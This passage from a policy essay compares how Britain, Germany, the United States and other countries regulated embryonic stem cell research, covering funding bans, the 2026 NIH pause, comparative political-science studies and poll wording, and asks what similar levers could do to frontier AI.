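Many American politicians were willing to use the criminal law. In July 2001 the House voted 265 to 162 to ban all human cloning, including research cloning, with up to ten years in prison. It passed a similar bill in 2003, but the Senate never voted on either. Some senators supported the House's approach and others wanted to ban only reproductive cloning, and neither group could find the 60 votes that most contested bills need there. Nearly everyone in Congress opposed cloning a child, yet the United States still has no federal law against it, because each side refused to ban reproductive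 cloning unless the bill also settled research cloning its way.

Abortion explains much of this deadlock. By the 1990s the two parties had taken opposite positions on it, and anti-abortion groups saw opposing embryo research as part of the same cause. Some Republicans disagreed with them, as the 2006 vote shows. But a permissive law needed the approval of the House, the Senate and the president, and a president who opposed the research needed only one-third of one chamber to sustain a veto. British ministers, who controlled the parliamentary timetable, faced no comparable obstacle.

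Opponents could restrict the research more easily through the annual budget than through a ban. Congress has to pass spending bills to keep the government running, and a member who wants to remove one paragraph from them must be willing to hold up a bill that funds much of the health department. Opponents of abortion had learned this in 1976, when they used the same spending bill to stop federal insurance from paying for most abortions. That measure, the Hyde Amendment, also gave them the argument that taxpayers shouldn't have to pay for something they consider killing, even if it is legal.

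Congress has since copied Dickey–Wicker from each year's spending bill into the next. Democrats kept it even in 2009 and 2010, when they controlled the presidency and both chambers. This fits Banchoff's account of path dependence well, although the United States had no regulator like the HFEA to defend the law. The amendment lasted mainly because removing it would have been politically harder than leaving it in.

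Supporters of research in the United States also had less national regulation to build on. Britain could add a research licence to a new national law on fertility treatment. In the United States, the states regulate most medical practice, and Congress had asked IVF clinics for little more than their success rates. A national licensing system would have needed a new federal body with authority over private clinics, and both anti-abortion groups and much of the fertility industry had reasons to oppose that.

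Both sides could accept a funding restriction, because opponents kept public money away from the destruction of embryos and supporters kept the research legal. Probably no one would have designed this policy from scratch, since it leaves the most contested step, destroying the embryo, to the laboratories the federal government controls least.

### States and private money

Private donors and universities responded first. In 2004 a Harvard team led by Douglas Melton announced 17 new stem cell lines derived without federal money. Laboratories with federal grants had to keep research on ineligible lines separate from their federally funded work, so some set up separate rooms or bought duplicates of equipment such as microscopes.

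Several states then offered their own public money. California's voters approved $3 billion in bonds through Proposition 71 in 2004, after a campaign by patients and scientists, and another $5.5 billion in 2020. The California Institute for Regenerative Medicine, which spends this money, still supports clinical trials (CIRM, 2026), though many of them do not involve embryonic cells. New York, Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey set up smaller programmes.

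Other states went the opposite way. South Dakota made research that destroys embryos a crime, and Louisiana protects IVF embryos by law. Because of the federal deadlock, rules came to differ among states almost as much as they do among European countries.

### The pause of January 2026

National politicians paid little attention to embryonic stem cells after the lawsuit. The Washington Examiner's *Anti-abortion Republicans call on NIH to stop human embryonic stem cell research* (2026) dates the lull in major policy debates from Obama's 2009 order. The lull ended on 23 January 2026, when NIH stopped reviewing new lines for its registry, the list of lines that federally funded scientists may use. A day earlier, the agency had announced that it would no longer support research with fetal tissue from elective abortions.

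The pause is narrower than a ban on funding. According to the NIH notice (2026), scientists may keep using the 503 lines already on the registry, more than 200 of which carry mutations linked to disease. The pause affects new lines much as Bush's cutoff date did, but it leaves scientists with far more existing lines. NIH described the pause as temporary and asked the public which research still needs embryonic cells and where other cells could replace them.

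Officials justified the review mainly on scientific grounds. Jim O'Neill, the deputy health secretary, argued in an NIH (2026) press release that iPS cells and adult stem cells had proved useful over 20 years and that Americans "deserve better alternatives". The agency also said that it had approved its last new line in December 2023, that scientists were submitting fewer lines, and that its spending on embryonic cells had levelled off since 2019 while spending on iPS cells kept rising.

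These figures suggest that a pause on new lines will disrupt less work than Bush's policy did. They don't show that embryonic cells are obsolete. Scientists may submit fewer lines because the 503 existing lines already meet most needs, and level spending suggests steady demand.

Twenty-three Republican members of Congress asked NIH on 24 April to go much further. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Grassley (2026), they asked it to end all funding for embryonic stem cell research and close the registry, which they called a "moral blot". Wicker, now a senator, signed first, 30 years after his amendment took effect. The legislators said that NIH had spent over $1.2 billion on the research between 2021 and 2024, and that more than 25 years of work had produced no treatment approved for sale in the United States. They contrasted this with adult stem cells, which doctors have used to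 treat well over two million patients. The Charlotte Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion research group, also welcomed the review in its public comment.

The comparison with adult cells is weaker than it looks. Most of those patients received transplants of blood-forming cells for cancers and blood disorders, which doctors were using decades before anyone isolated human embryonic stem cells. The success of these transplants does not show that adult cells could replace the nerve cells lost in Parkinson's disease. iPS cells are a more serious alternative because, like embryonic stem cells, they are pluripotent.

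Scientific societies value iPS cells but reject the idea that they make embryonic cells unnecessary. FASEB (2026), a coalition of 20 American societies, asked NIH to resume its reviews and also wanted more money for better standards and shared banks of iPS cells. The International Society for Stem Cell Research called embryonic cells a "gold standard" for pluripotency. It also pointed to late-stage trials of treatments made from them for type 1 diabetes and Parkinson's disease, as the Progress Educational Trust (PET) reported.

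The society added that new restrictions "would not prevent a single human embryo from being destroyed", since Dickey–Wicker already bars federal funding for deriving stem cell lines. This is true of lines already on the registry but less certain for new ones, because a laboratory has less reason to derive a line that federally funded scientists cannot use.

NIH does not appear to have announced a decision since the comment period closed in April, and its registry page carries the notice of the pause. Congress could act first. Robert Aderholt, who signed the April letter, chairs the subcommittee that drafts the health department's spending bill. The full House Appropriations Committee approved the 2027 bill in June by 34 votes to 28 (*Committee Approves FY27 Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education Appropriations Act*, 2026).

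iPS cells have changed the politics of the issue even though the science is unsettled. In 2001 an opponent of embryo research had to ask patients to give up a possible cure. Now the same opponent can offer them another route to it, and an official can stop funding embryonic cells without taking a public position on the moral status of embryos.

### The same lever for dangerous pathogens

The federal government has recently restricted funding for gain-of-function research, for a reason unrelated to abortion. This research alters an organism to give it new or stronger abilities, and some of it makes pathogens more harmful or more contagious. Critics fear that an altered pathogen could escape and start a pandemic. Some American politicians believe that COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan, and this belief made them more willing to act.

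In a May 2025 executive order, President Trump told agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and to write a permanent policy within 120 days (White House, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, 2025). NIH suspended funding for 40 experiments that July (Reason, 2025). The permanent policy took more than 14 months. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya announced its release in July 2026 and called it the first explicit prohibition on such research.

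The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for work that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist treatment, and recreating one that has died out. If a project might produce such an outcome, an independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that NIH had already flagged stayed on hold until the new procedures were ready.

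These rules extend further into institutions than the stem cell policies did. Under Bush, a university could use private money for any stem cell research if it kept its accounts and equipment separate. A university that takes federal money for life sciences must now check all its life sciences research against the definitions, whoever pays for it, and report any dangerous or potentially dangerous projects to its main federal funder each year. An institution that violates the rules can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years, which few research universities could afford.

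The policy largely cannot bind a company that takes no federal money. It only encourages the company to adopt similar procedures, and warns that it may otherwise lose eligibility for future grants and contracts. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would require further legislation. Trump's order had asked for a plan to cover research without federal funding, and for a draft law if agencies lacked the authority to carry it out. More than a year later, the policy still left this to a working group.

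Religious conflict therefore cannot be the only reason American governments restrict funding. A president can change the terms of federal grants without a vote in Congress, and most academic biology depends on those grants. The United States can also regulate private biology directly. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress required every laboratory holding certain dangerous pathogens and toxins to register with the government, regardless of who funded it. The attacks had frightened both parties into acting, while decades of argument over embryos have not produced a similar law.

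### What could the funding lever do to AI?

Frontier AI depends very little on federal grants. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta pay for their largest models with investors' money and their own revenue, and a single large company can spend more on data centres in a year than the federal government spends on civilian AI research. Grants matter far more to universities, which train many of the researchers these companies hire. An AI funding ban modelled on Dickey–Wicker would therefore restrict academic work, including safety research, but barely affect the most capable models.

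A funding restriction also addresses some objections better than others. It may partly satisfy people who think destroying embryos is wrong, because taxpayers are no longer complicit. But it does almost nothing for someone who fears that a superintelligence could escape human control if a private company builds it instead. The gain-of-function policy has the same weakness, since a pathogen from a private laboratory can spread just as easily.

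That policy is also lenient toward AI in biology. It exempts purely computational research, even the design of new biological agents, unless the research involves a country, institution or person that the government considers a security concern. The restrictions begin when a scientist proposes to make what the software has designed. The White House will convene a group to monitor the combination of AI and biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

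Spending bills can sometimes stop private work as well. Since 2015 Congress has used them to prevent the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any proposal to start a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo. Clinical trials of this kind need the FDA's permission, so the measure in effect bans them nationwide, even if private investors would pay for them. A similar measure could not stop frontier AI development at present, because companies don't need a federal agency's permission to train a model. If Congress ever required licences for AI, opponents could use spending bills to block them or to stop the regulator from enforcing its rules.

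The government has some influence over AI companies as a customer. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The government could make safety testing a condition of such contracts and, as in the gain-of-function policy, extend the condition to everything a contractor does. But a company that earns most of its money elsewhere can give up a contract more easily than a university can give up its NIH grants.

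Controlling the supply of chips is probably the strongest way to restrict AI, because frontier models need very large numbers of advanced processors and only a few companies can design or manufacture them. Export law lets the Commerce Department require licences for sales abroad, and since 2022 the department has used this power to restrict what Chinese companies can buy. The same law gives it no general authority over how American companies use chips in the United States. Limiting training at home would probably require a new statute, and Congress could not agree on one for cloning.

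Data centres also need a lot of electricity. Federal agencies license nuclear reactors, regulate electricity transmission between states and control large areas of public land, while state and local governments make many of the other decisions. A government that wanted to slow AI could delay permits. In July 2025, Trump instead ordered agencies to speed them up.

If the parties came to disagree about AI as they did about embryos, the most likely federal result would therefore be no restriction. Opponents of embryo research could block federal funding when they failed to pass a ban, but opponents of frontier AI have no alternative nearly as effective. States could still act, as they did on stem cells. In December 2025 Trump tried to discourage them by ordering the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered too burdensome.

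## What do comparisons of many countries say about the causes?

Britain, Germany and the United States differ in their churches, party systems, courts and earlier laws, so comparing the three cannot show which of these mattered most. Political scientists have tried to find out by comparing more governments, from the American states to a worldwide sample of 50 countries. Some of their results conflict, and the samples are small for the number of possible causes.

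### The standard explanations

Fink (2008), in *Politics as Usual or Bringing Religion Back In*, examined four possible influences on embryo research laws: parties, institutions, economic interests and religion. If these influences matter, laws should be stricter where Christian Democrats are strong, and opponents of the research should win more restrictions where the political system gives them many chances to intervene. Countries with large biotechnology industries should be more permissive, and mostly Catholic countries should be stricter, because the Catholic Church teaches that human life deserves protection from conception.

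To test such predictions, a researcher has to turn each law into a number. Fink's earlier paper, *Live and let…* (2005), measured how strict the law was in 21 countries. A much larger sample would have to include countries with little embryo research to regulate.

The standard explanations account rather well for differences in embryo law among members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, but Germany is the exception. Structural factors suggest it should be at the forefront of reproductive medicine, according to *Strange bedfellows*, a study of how individual members of the German parliament voted on genetic testing of IVF embryos. The study attributes the country's strictness to its alliance of Christian Democrats and the New Left. A statistical model that gives each party a separate effect will handle this badly, because it may treat a strong left as a reason to expect permissive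 law, when much of the German left wanted restrictions.

Political institutions have explained the least in these comparisons. *Policy Struggle on Reproduction* (Engeli 2012) reviews earlier research and reports that most comparative studies found no independent effect of institutions on reproductive policy. It made no systematic difference whether a state was federal or unitary, or parliamentary or presidential. Institutions that make all legislation harder to pass tend to preserve the existing rules, whatever those are, so they need not make a country's policy stricter or looser on average. In the United States, for example, the Senate and the presidential veto blocked cloning bans as well as permissive laws.

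### Which combinations lead to strict law?

In *Diverging against all odds*, Engeli and Rothmayr Allison (2013) asked why Western European stem cell policies ranged from general bans to permissive rules, when governments that followed the large financial and scientific interests involved should all have been permissive. Among the several explanations they compared, a country's earlier policy on assisted reproduction (IVF and related treatments) stood out, with a strong and systematic effect on its later stem cell rules.

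They used qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), which the sociologist Charles Ragin introduced in 1987 (Marx, Rihoux and Ragin, 2013, *The origins, development, and application of Qualitative Comparative Analysis*). In QCA, the researcher records which conditions are present in each country, groups countries with the same combination, and checks whether the countries in each group chose the same policy. Ordinary regression instead estimates the average effect of each cause across all the countries. The table shows how QCA works with 12 invented countries.

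| Strict earlier fertility law | Strong Christian Democrats | Large biotech industry | Number of countries | Later stem cell law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 | Restrictive |
| Yes | Yes | No | 3 | Restrictive |
| Yes | No | Yes | 1 | Restrictive |
| Yes | No | No | 0 | Unknown |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2 | Permissive |
| No | Yes | No | 0 | Unknown |
| No | No | Yes | 3 | Permissive |
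| No | No | No | 1 | Permissive |

The first two rows differ only in the biotech industry, and all five countries in them are restrictive. The industry therefore makes no difference when the other two conditions are present. The first and third rows differ only in the strength of Christian Democrats, and the countries in both are restrictive. So a strict earlier law led to restriction whenever at least one of the other conditions was present.

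No country in the table had a strict earlier law without either of the other two conditions. If the researcher assumes that such a country would also have been restrictive, the answer becomes simpler, because a strict earlier law is then enough by itself. Real studies also need assumptions like this, because some combinations of conditions have never occurred.

Now suppose a thirteenth country has all three conditions but a permissive stem cell law. Only two of the three countries in the first row would then be restrictive. Researchers often require 75 or 80% agreement before they accept a row, so they would drop this one. The remaining rows would then show that a strict earlier law leads to restriction when exactly one of the other conditions is present, which makes little sense as a theory. The broad pattern would survive, because six of the seven countries with a strict earlier law would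 still be restrictive, but the exact formula can depend on a single country.

### Switzerland as the awkward case

Switzerland resembles the thirteenth country, because it later allowed scientists to derive stem cells even though its fertility law was almost as strict as Germany's. According to Rothmayr, both countries prohibited egg donation, embryo donation, surrogacy, the freezing of embryos, genetic testing of embryos before transfer, and the transfer of more than three embryos to a woman.

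Courts may explain some of the later difference between Swiss and German stem cell law. In the 1980s several Swiss cantons wrote their own fertility laws, and St. Gallen banned almost every technique, including IVF. In 1989 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court ruled that such general prohibitions were unconstitutional. Opponents of total bans then cited the ruling in the federal parliament to argue that these bans violated personal freedom. German politicians worried instead that their own court would reject a law for being too permissive. The Swiss ruling concerned fertility treatment, so it cannot fully explain a stem cell law passed more than a decade later. Still, a researcher who scored only the two countries' fertility statutes would treat them as nearly identical and miss the difference in constitutional law.

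Engeli's own analysis covers abortion and assisted reproduction in France and Switzerland since the 1970s. It uses a version of QCA in which a condition can be partly present, so a country might score 0.7 for a strong women's movement. Engeli found little evidence that institutions affected policy. The medical profession gained influence over time, while opponents of abortion seem to have gradually lost it. Engeli also suggests, plausibly, that governments keep earlier rules because a major change would reopen a moral conflict that divides voters, and so lose more votes than leaving the law alone.

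*Regulating Biomedicine*, by Varone, Engeli and Rothmayr Allison, compared two generations of rules in ten countries in Europe and North America, and found that some had relaxed restrictive laws while others had tightened permissive ones. A country's first law is still a useful guide to its second, but a forecast based on it alone would be wrong for some countries.

### Fifty countries and a regression

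*Determinants of National Policy on Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (Hughes, 2015), a doctoral dissertation at Auburn University, used a much larger sample of 50 countries and classified their policies as permissive or not. Permissive policies were less likely in more religious countries and more likely in those with more public research funding. Hughes found no relationship between permissiveness and private funding, literacy, the age of the population, or the type or size of government.

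Hughes used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a permissive policy. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If p is the probability of a permissive policy, the model is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁ × religiosity + b₂ × public funding + …

The coefficient b₁ measures how much the logarithm of the odds changes when religiosity rises by one unit and the other factors stay the same. If b₁ were −0.7, a number invented for this example, each additional unit of religiosity would multiply the odds by about 0.5. A country with a 60% chance of a permissive policy has odds of 1.5. One more unit of religiosity would reduce the odds to 0.75, a chance of 43%. A country that started at 90% would fall only to 82%. The same coefficient therefore changes the probability more for a country near 50% than for one that was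 almost certain to be permissive.

The result for religiosity is fairly easy to believe, because stem cell laws clearly did not make countries religious. The result for public funding is harder to interpret. Governments rarely pay for research they have banned, so permissive policy may lead to funding, and a strong national research system may encourage both. *Ethics vs. Innovation* (2007) similarly concludes that innovation is lower in countries with strict embryo laws mainly because of older differences between national research systems.

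Hughes interprets the findings as evidence that two cultural factors, religion and a pro-science attitude, influence policy. Hughes cites public and private funding as evidence of that attitude, although the regression shows no relationship between private funding and policy.

The factors without a clear effect may still matter. By a common rule of thumb, logistic regression needs about ten cases of the rarer outcome for each factor. Hughes considered seven factors, and even if the 50 countries had divided evenly, there would have been fewer than four such cases per factor. With so little data, the analysis could easily miss a moderate effect of literacy or type of government. Hughes also did not include earlier fertility law, which Engeli and Rothmayr Allison considered the most important factor.

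### The American states

American states allow a different kind of comparison because they share a federal constitution and a two-party system. *What Drives States to Restrict Stem Cell Research* (Hearn, Lacy and Levine, 2009) examined when states first restricted the research, either by outlawing a practice or by limiting the use of state money. Michigan was the first in the data, in 1998, and seven more states had followed by 2007.

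The study used a Cox model, which estimates how likely a state without such a policy is to adopt one in a given year. States with a Republican governor, conservative citizens or low unemployment were more likely to adopt one. So were states whose neighbours had already passed stem cell laws of any type, even supportive ones, though conservative and liberal states responded differently to their neighbours. The unemployment result may mean that a state with plenty of jobs finds it easier to turn away a new industry.

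Eight adoptions are very few for a model with at least four causes and an interaction between two of them. The model also left out religious preferences, so conservative ideology may partly stand in for religion. *The origins of human embryonic stem cell research policies* (Levine, Lacy and Hearn, 2013), a later study by the same team, covered supportive policies as well. It found that party politics and neighbouring states still mattered, and that the strength of a state's scientific community and its existing laws on moral questions such as abortion also mattered. The influence of existing laws broadly agrees with the European finding about earlier law.

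### Why the studies disagree

The main disagreement is about religion. Hughes found that it mattered across 50 countries, while Engeli and Rothmayr Allison considered earlier law the most important cause. Differences between the samples may explain part of the disagreement. Hughes's 50 countries must include many outside Western Europe, and they probably vary more in religiosity than Western European countries do. A cause will seem less important in a sample where it varies little.

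Researchers also measure religion in different ways. Hughes used religiosity, others emphasise whether a state is Catholic, and still others look at Christian Democratic parties. Conclusions about a country can therefore depend on the measure used. *The impact of religion on human embryonic stem cell regulations* points out that Spain, for example, is mostly Catholic but has permissive rules.

A country's classification also depends on the year studied. A study that used French law as it stood in 2000 would classify France differently from one that used the law of 2014. *A matter of timing* (Budde, Knill and colleagues, 2018) broadly attributes the contradictory results of studies of religion and morality policy to timing. *Religious Tides*, a related conference paper by members of the same team, describes the influence of religion as an inverse U, rising and then falling. If that is right,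 two careful studies of different decades could reach different conclusions.

The way researchers classify laws can matter just as much. In a European review, 63% of the countries studied fell into the two most permissive categories, whereas in the worldwide count based on the Hinxton data, a large majority were restrictive or prohibitive. The two studies differ in both their samples and their definitions of a restrictive law. Sorting countries into only two groups makes this problem worse, because compromises like Germany's on imports don't fit well in either group.

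Hughes could also be right along with Engeli and Rothmayr Allison, if religion acts through earlier law. In Germany the churches and the Christian Democrats supported the strict Act of 1990, which limited what parliament considered in 2002. If that happened in many countries, a researcher who left out earlier law would find a large effect of religion, but one who compared only countries with similar earlier laws would find that religion added little, because it would have had most of its influence when those laws were passed.

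### Twenty countries and five causes

Even with perfect measurements, the effects of the suspected causes would be hard to separate because the causes tend to occur together. For example, suppose that ten of 20 hypothetical countries are mostly Catholic. Nine of the Catholic countries have a strict earlier fertility law, and so does one of the others. All nine Catholic countries with a strict law restrict stem cell research, and all nine non-Catholic countries without one permit it. This pattern shows that religion and earlier law together are associated with restriction, but not how much each contributes.

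Only the two remaining countries can show whether religion or earlier law explains the restrictions. Suppose the Catholic country without a strict earlier law is permissive, and the non-Catholic country with one is restrictive. Then earlier law explains all 20 cases. If these two countries had made the opposite choices, religion would explain all 20. Misclassifying just these two countries could therefore reverse the conclusion.

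The problem gets much worse with five causes, because five conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways, and 20 countries leave at least 12 of those combinations empty. If the causes are correlated, most countries fall into a few combinations and many more are empty.

Regression has the same difficulty, which appears as a wider margin of error. The margin for one cause is 1/√(1 − R²) times what it would be if the causes were unrelated, where R² is the share of that cause's variation that the other four predict. Suppose a strict earlier law makes later policy half a step stricter on the four-step Hinxton scale, and 20 countries with unrelated causes would give a margin of 0.4 of a step. The researcher would probably detect the effect. If the other causes predict 80% of the variation in earlier law, the margin grows to about 0.9, and an estimate of half a step is compatible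 with anything from a slight loosening to a tightening of almost one and a half steps. Restoring the original precision would take roughly 100 similar countries, and there aren't that many with comparable laboratories and legislatures.

Histories of single countries help because they show the order of events. Unlike a table of 20 countries, Banchoff's comparison of Britain and Germany and McManigal's interviews can show what politicians thought they were free to change.

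### A ranking of the causes

The evidence is strongest for earlier law. Engeli and Rothmayr Allison found its effect across Western Europe, the work on American states supports the same conclusion, and the British history shows how it operated. Earlier law is very probably one of the top two causes, but it is uncertain how much effect it has of its own and how much it merely reflects older attitudes. In a working paper, Sterk found that Germany's 2011 debate on embryo testing repeated the arguments and cross-party coalitions of 2002, but this cannot settle the question because either the earlier law or lasting attitudes could explain it.

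If earlier law has its own effect, the laws that already apply to software, data and product safety should help predict a country's AI restrictions, and its embryo law would be of little use. If earlier law mostly reflects a lasting distrust of new technology, countries that were strict about embryo research should tend to be strict about AI as well.

Religion ranks second as a cause, behind earlier law, and could well be first. Hughes found its effect in the largest sample, and its total influence may exceed that of earlier law if religious politics also produced many of the early fertility laws. It is fairly safe to say that religion mattered, but much less clear whether the important part is personal devotion, Catholic tradition or the strength of religious parties.

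The influence of scientists and doctors ranks a distant third among the causes. The strength of the scientific community mattered in the American states, and the medical profession gained influence in France and Switzerland. But permissive laws also attract scientists and money, so some of this apparent influence may be an effect of the laws rather than a cause. Better data on when scientists organised and when laws changed could easily change this ranking.

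Economic competition has the weakest support as an explanation for why countries differed. Their laws stayed far apart, although competition should have pushed them all towards permissive rules, and Hughes found no effect of private funding. Its ranking of fourth is moderately secure, but competition could still have helped to loosen laws over time without making them alike.

Moral framing cannot be ranked here because none of these studies measured it. Politicians in nearly every country argued about embryos as a question of right and wrong, so moral framing cannot explain why some countries banned the research and others licensed it. It may still explain why so many parliaments thought the subject needed a special law.

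## How much did moral framing matter, and does AI have an equivalent?

Both sides in the embryo debate claimed to be defending life. Opponents argued that an embryo is a human life that the state must protect, while supporters argued that society has a duty to heal the sick.

In 2006, European research ministers discussed whether the next EU research budget should pay for work on embryonic stem cells. Germany's minister, Annette Schavan, said her country wanted "no financial incentives to kill embryos". Portugal's minister, José Mariano Gago, said he hoped none of the ministers would ever need a dementia treatment that did not yet exist. Gottweis, Metzler and Griessler, who quote both ministers in *Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research Between Politics and Ethics*, argue that each position had an emotional power that went beyond logic, and that hope of a cure could even override a person's religious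 principles.

### The dispute over "pre-embryo"

In Britain, part of the argument was about the word "embryo", which the Warnock report had used for every stage from fertilisation onwards. In April 1986 Anne McLaren, the only embryologist on the committee, told the journal Nature that she had been wrong to accept this. Most cells in the early cluster form the placenta and other supporting tissue, and only a small group becomes the embryo proper, at about the time the primitive streak appears. She therefore wanted a separate name for the first two weeks. The voluntary licensing body, which she also belonged to, adopted "pre-embryo" in its first report that spring.

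The Spectator (1986) accepted that the scientists believed in the term "pre-embryo", but called it "thoroughly dishonest" if they meant it to hide the continuous development of human life from conception. The Duke of Norfolk, a leading Catholic peer, went further in March 1989 when he asked the Lords to ban embryo research. He said that someone had invented the word to make the exploitation of embryos seem respectable, according to Hansard (1989), the record of parliamentary debates. The scientific journal Nature also dismissed the term as "a cop-out" in a 1987 editorial, quoted in First Things (2009), a religious magazine hostile to the research.

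The word also reached patients. In July 1990 Lord Kennet complained that the licensing body wanted it on the forms people signed to donate their embryos to research, although the health department, the Medical Research Council and the Warnock committee had all avoided it. The minister replied that the licensing body could choose its own wording (Hansard (1990)).

It is hard to tell how many votes the term changed. The sociologist Michael Mulkay studied the debates and concluded in 1994 that it "helped to resolve the moral problem of embryo research" (quoted in First Things' *Politicizing Science*). He allowed that the word may have convinced some people that the research did not involve human beings, or may have given people who already thought so a way to say it. Only the first would mean that the wording changed the outcome. His later book, *The Embryo Research Debate* (1997), credits the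 victory to many factors, including winning over a substantial number of politicians who had firmly opposed the research.

In *Anne McLaren and the Human Embryo Research Debates in Britain, 1982–1990*, Bigg connects the term to the promise of testing embryos for inherited disease. McLaren combined biological, legal, clinical and emotional arguments so that people with different concerns could support the same policy. When Bigg later interviewed scientists, they played down this work and said they had simply passed on the facts.

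Britain's 1990 Act suggests that supporters of embryo research did not need the word "pre-embryo" to win the vote. The Act defines embryos as existing from fertilisation onwards, as opponents wanted, but still lets scientists use them. Germany's Act of the same year also counts a fertilised egg as an embryo, but it bans the research.

In the 1989 Lords debate, each side also had to answer the other's moral claim. Norfolk spent much of his speech on medicine, listing advances against blood disorders that scientists had made without human embryos. Lord Meston, who opposed the bill, replied that it would allow IVF while making criminals of the scientists trying to improve it. He added that many early embryos are lost naturally. Meston thought Parliament would never agree on the status of the embryo and should evaluate the benefits of the research instead. This apparently neutral approach favours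 the research, because someone who believes an embryo is a person won't accept that benefits can settle the matter.

### How the wording of polls changed the majority

American campaigners on both sides could cite polls that supported them. Matthew Nisbet, a communication researcher, reviewed more than 150 polls for a study described in Ohio State University's *As Stem-Cell Debate Heats Up, Public Still Uninformed And Undecided* (2004). In 2001 a diabetes charity asked about extra embryos "donated to research" and mentioned possible cures for eight diseases or injuries, and 65% supported the research. The Catholic bishops' poll that year described experiments on "live" embryos that would be "destroyed in their first week of development" at taxpayers' expense, and 70% were opposed.

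Those polls questioned different people, which could explain part of the gap. *Public Opinion and the Embryo Debates* (Levin, 2008) avoided this problem by asking the same 1,003 Americans several versions of the question. The table shows the results.

| What the question emphasised | Supported research | Opposed research |
|---|---|---|
| Stem cell research in general, with no mention of embryos | 69% | 19% |
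| Diseases cost society more than the destruction of embryos does | 54% | 39% |
| Using, "and therefore destroying", unwanted IVF embryos | 47% | 48% |
| Whether destroying embryos is ethical, with one reason on each side | 41% | 51% |
| An embryo is "a developing human life" and should not be destroyed | 33% | 62% |

At least 16% must have agreed with both statements, since 54% agreed with the one about disease and 62% with the one about human life. Levin, who worked at a conservative think tank, concluded that most Americans had no settled view and responded to whichever part of the problem they had just heard about. Only 17% said they were very familiar with stem cell research. On the question about unwanted IVF embryos, more people were strongly opposed (34%) than strongly in favour (26%), a difference in intensity that the totals don't show.

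Small changes in question wording also affected support. *Public opinion on medical technologies derived from stem cell research* (2008), in Science and Engineering Indicators, reports a 2006 survey in which 45% favoured human cloning technology if scientists used it only to develop new treatments. Support fell to 35% when respondents were told that this meant creating embryos for their stem cells.

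When pollsters asked Americans to choose between stem cell research and the potential life of embryos, respondents leaned somewhat towards research, in years when their government was restricting funding for it. In a 2002 Pew Research Center survey, 47% of those following the issue thought the research mattered more, and 39% thought the embryos' potential life did. Gallup found in 2001 that 36% of Americans believed embryos deserved the same protection as human life, while 60% saw only the potential for life.

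Banchoff notes that in other countries too, national polls tended to show majorities against the research when they stressed the destruction of embryos, and majorities for it when they stressed therapies. Moral framing can't explain the differences between national laws, because a politician in almost any of these countries could have used either argument and found a receptive public.

Framing could still have mattered if the same argument carried more weight in some countries than in others. Germany's constitutional protection of dignity gave opponents a legal argument that British opponents lacked. Gottweis and colleagues emphasise trust in institutions, and point out that Britain could give oversight of stem cells to a regulator people already knew, while Germany, Austria, Italy and the United States set up new ethics bodies. In both explanations, institutions account for the difference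 between countries, and framing is at most how those institutions affected regulation.

### Austria avoided the question

Moral conflict can also discourage politicians from legislating. Austria's fertility law of 1992 forbids scientists to derive stem cells from surplus embryos, but no Austrian law regulates research on imported cells. *Human embryonic stem cell research* (Hager, 2024) analysed politicians' media statements on five occasions between 2001 and 2013 when the subject came up. Most politicians from the conservative People's Party and two parties further right rejected the research on moral grounds, yet avoided a debate about regulating it. The Social Democrats largely ignored the issue. Only the Greens pursued it, and their science spokesman wanted to allow research on surplus embryos, which Germany's Greens had opposed.

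At a conference in Vienna in January 2008, politicians from several parties called for a stem cell law. The government's bioethics commission recommended in March 2009 that scientists be allowed to use surplus embryos, but only the Green spokesman welcomed the recommendation. The cabinet asked the science minister to settle the matter, but neither he nor his successor did. In April 2013 the People's Party called off a meeting on a parliamentary inquiry, saying it had no time.

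Hager calls this non-decision-making, political scientists' term for keeping a question off the agenda. The parties feared that a debate about embryos would revive older conflicts over abortion and fertility treatment. Hager infers this motive mainly from public statements, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the parties avoided the subject. But Erich Griessler's earlier study of Austria also pointed to abortion as a reason.

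Moral disapproval does not always lead to strict law. In a 2010 survey, only about 39% of Austrians would have allowed embryonic stem cell research, the lowest share in the European Union, yet Austrian scientists can import cells without the cutoff date and permits that Germany requires. No large Austrian party expected to gain from acting on the public's disapproval.

### Was the argument really about embryos?

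When President Bush vetoed the stem cell bill in July 2006, he appeared with 18 families who had "adopted" frozen embryos that other couples no longer needed. He did not criticise IVF, although clinics routinely create embryos that nobody will use. Green (2008), in *Embryo as epiphenomenon*, argues that this position makes little sense unless it was a defence of the traditional family rather than of embryos, because IVF helped married couples have children while embryo research represented scientific ambition and individual choice.

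Green, a bioethicist who served on the 1994 NIH panel, sees other conflicts behind the debate as well. People in the American South resented the educated elites of the coasts, and opposing embryo research was one way to express that resentment. Religious organisations needed causes to keep their members loyal. Green admits that Catholic teaching is more consistent than Bush's position, because it also rejects IVF.

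A simpler explanation is that restricting IVF would have lost Bush votes. Levin's survey suggests that many Americans had doubts about fertility treatment, since 63% supported creating an IVF embryo to implant immediately but only 39% supported creating one to freeze for later. Politicians may have left IVF alone because it had many patients and the public sympathized with them. People can also sincerely hold a moral belief without applying it to every case.

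Green's argument is more useful as a prediction. He expected better philosophical arguments to change few minds, and thought positions would shift only when the social conflicts behind them changed. Wicker's support for the Republican letter of April 2026 is consistent with this prediction.

### What each kind of restriction protects

Bans on embryo research protect the embryos that scientists would experiment on. Supporters and opponents of these bans agree about what happens to the embryo but disagree about whether it is wrong. Most proposals to restrict frontier AI, including bills to ban superintelligence, would protect people from what an AI system might do. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be terrible if AI escaped human control and killed people, but they disagree about how likely that is and which systems could do it.

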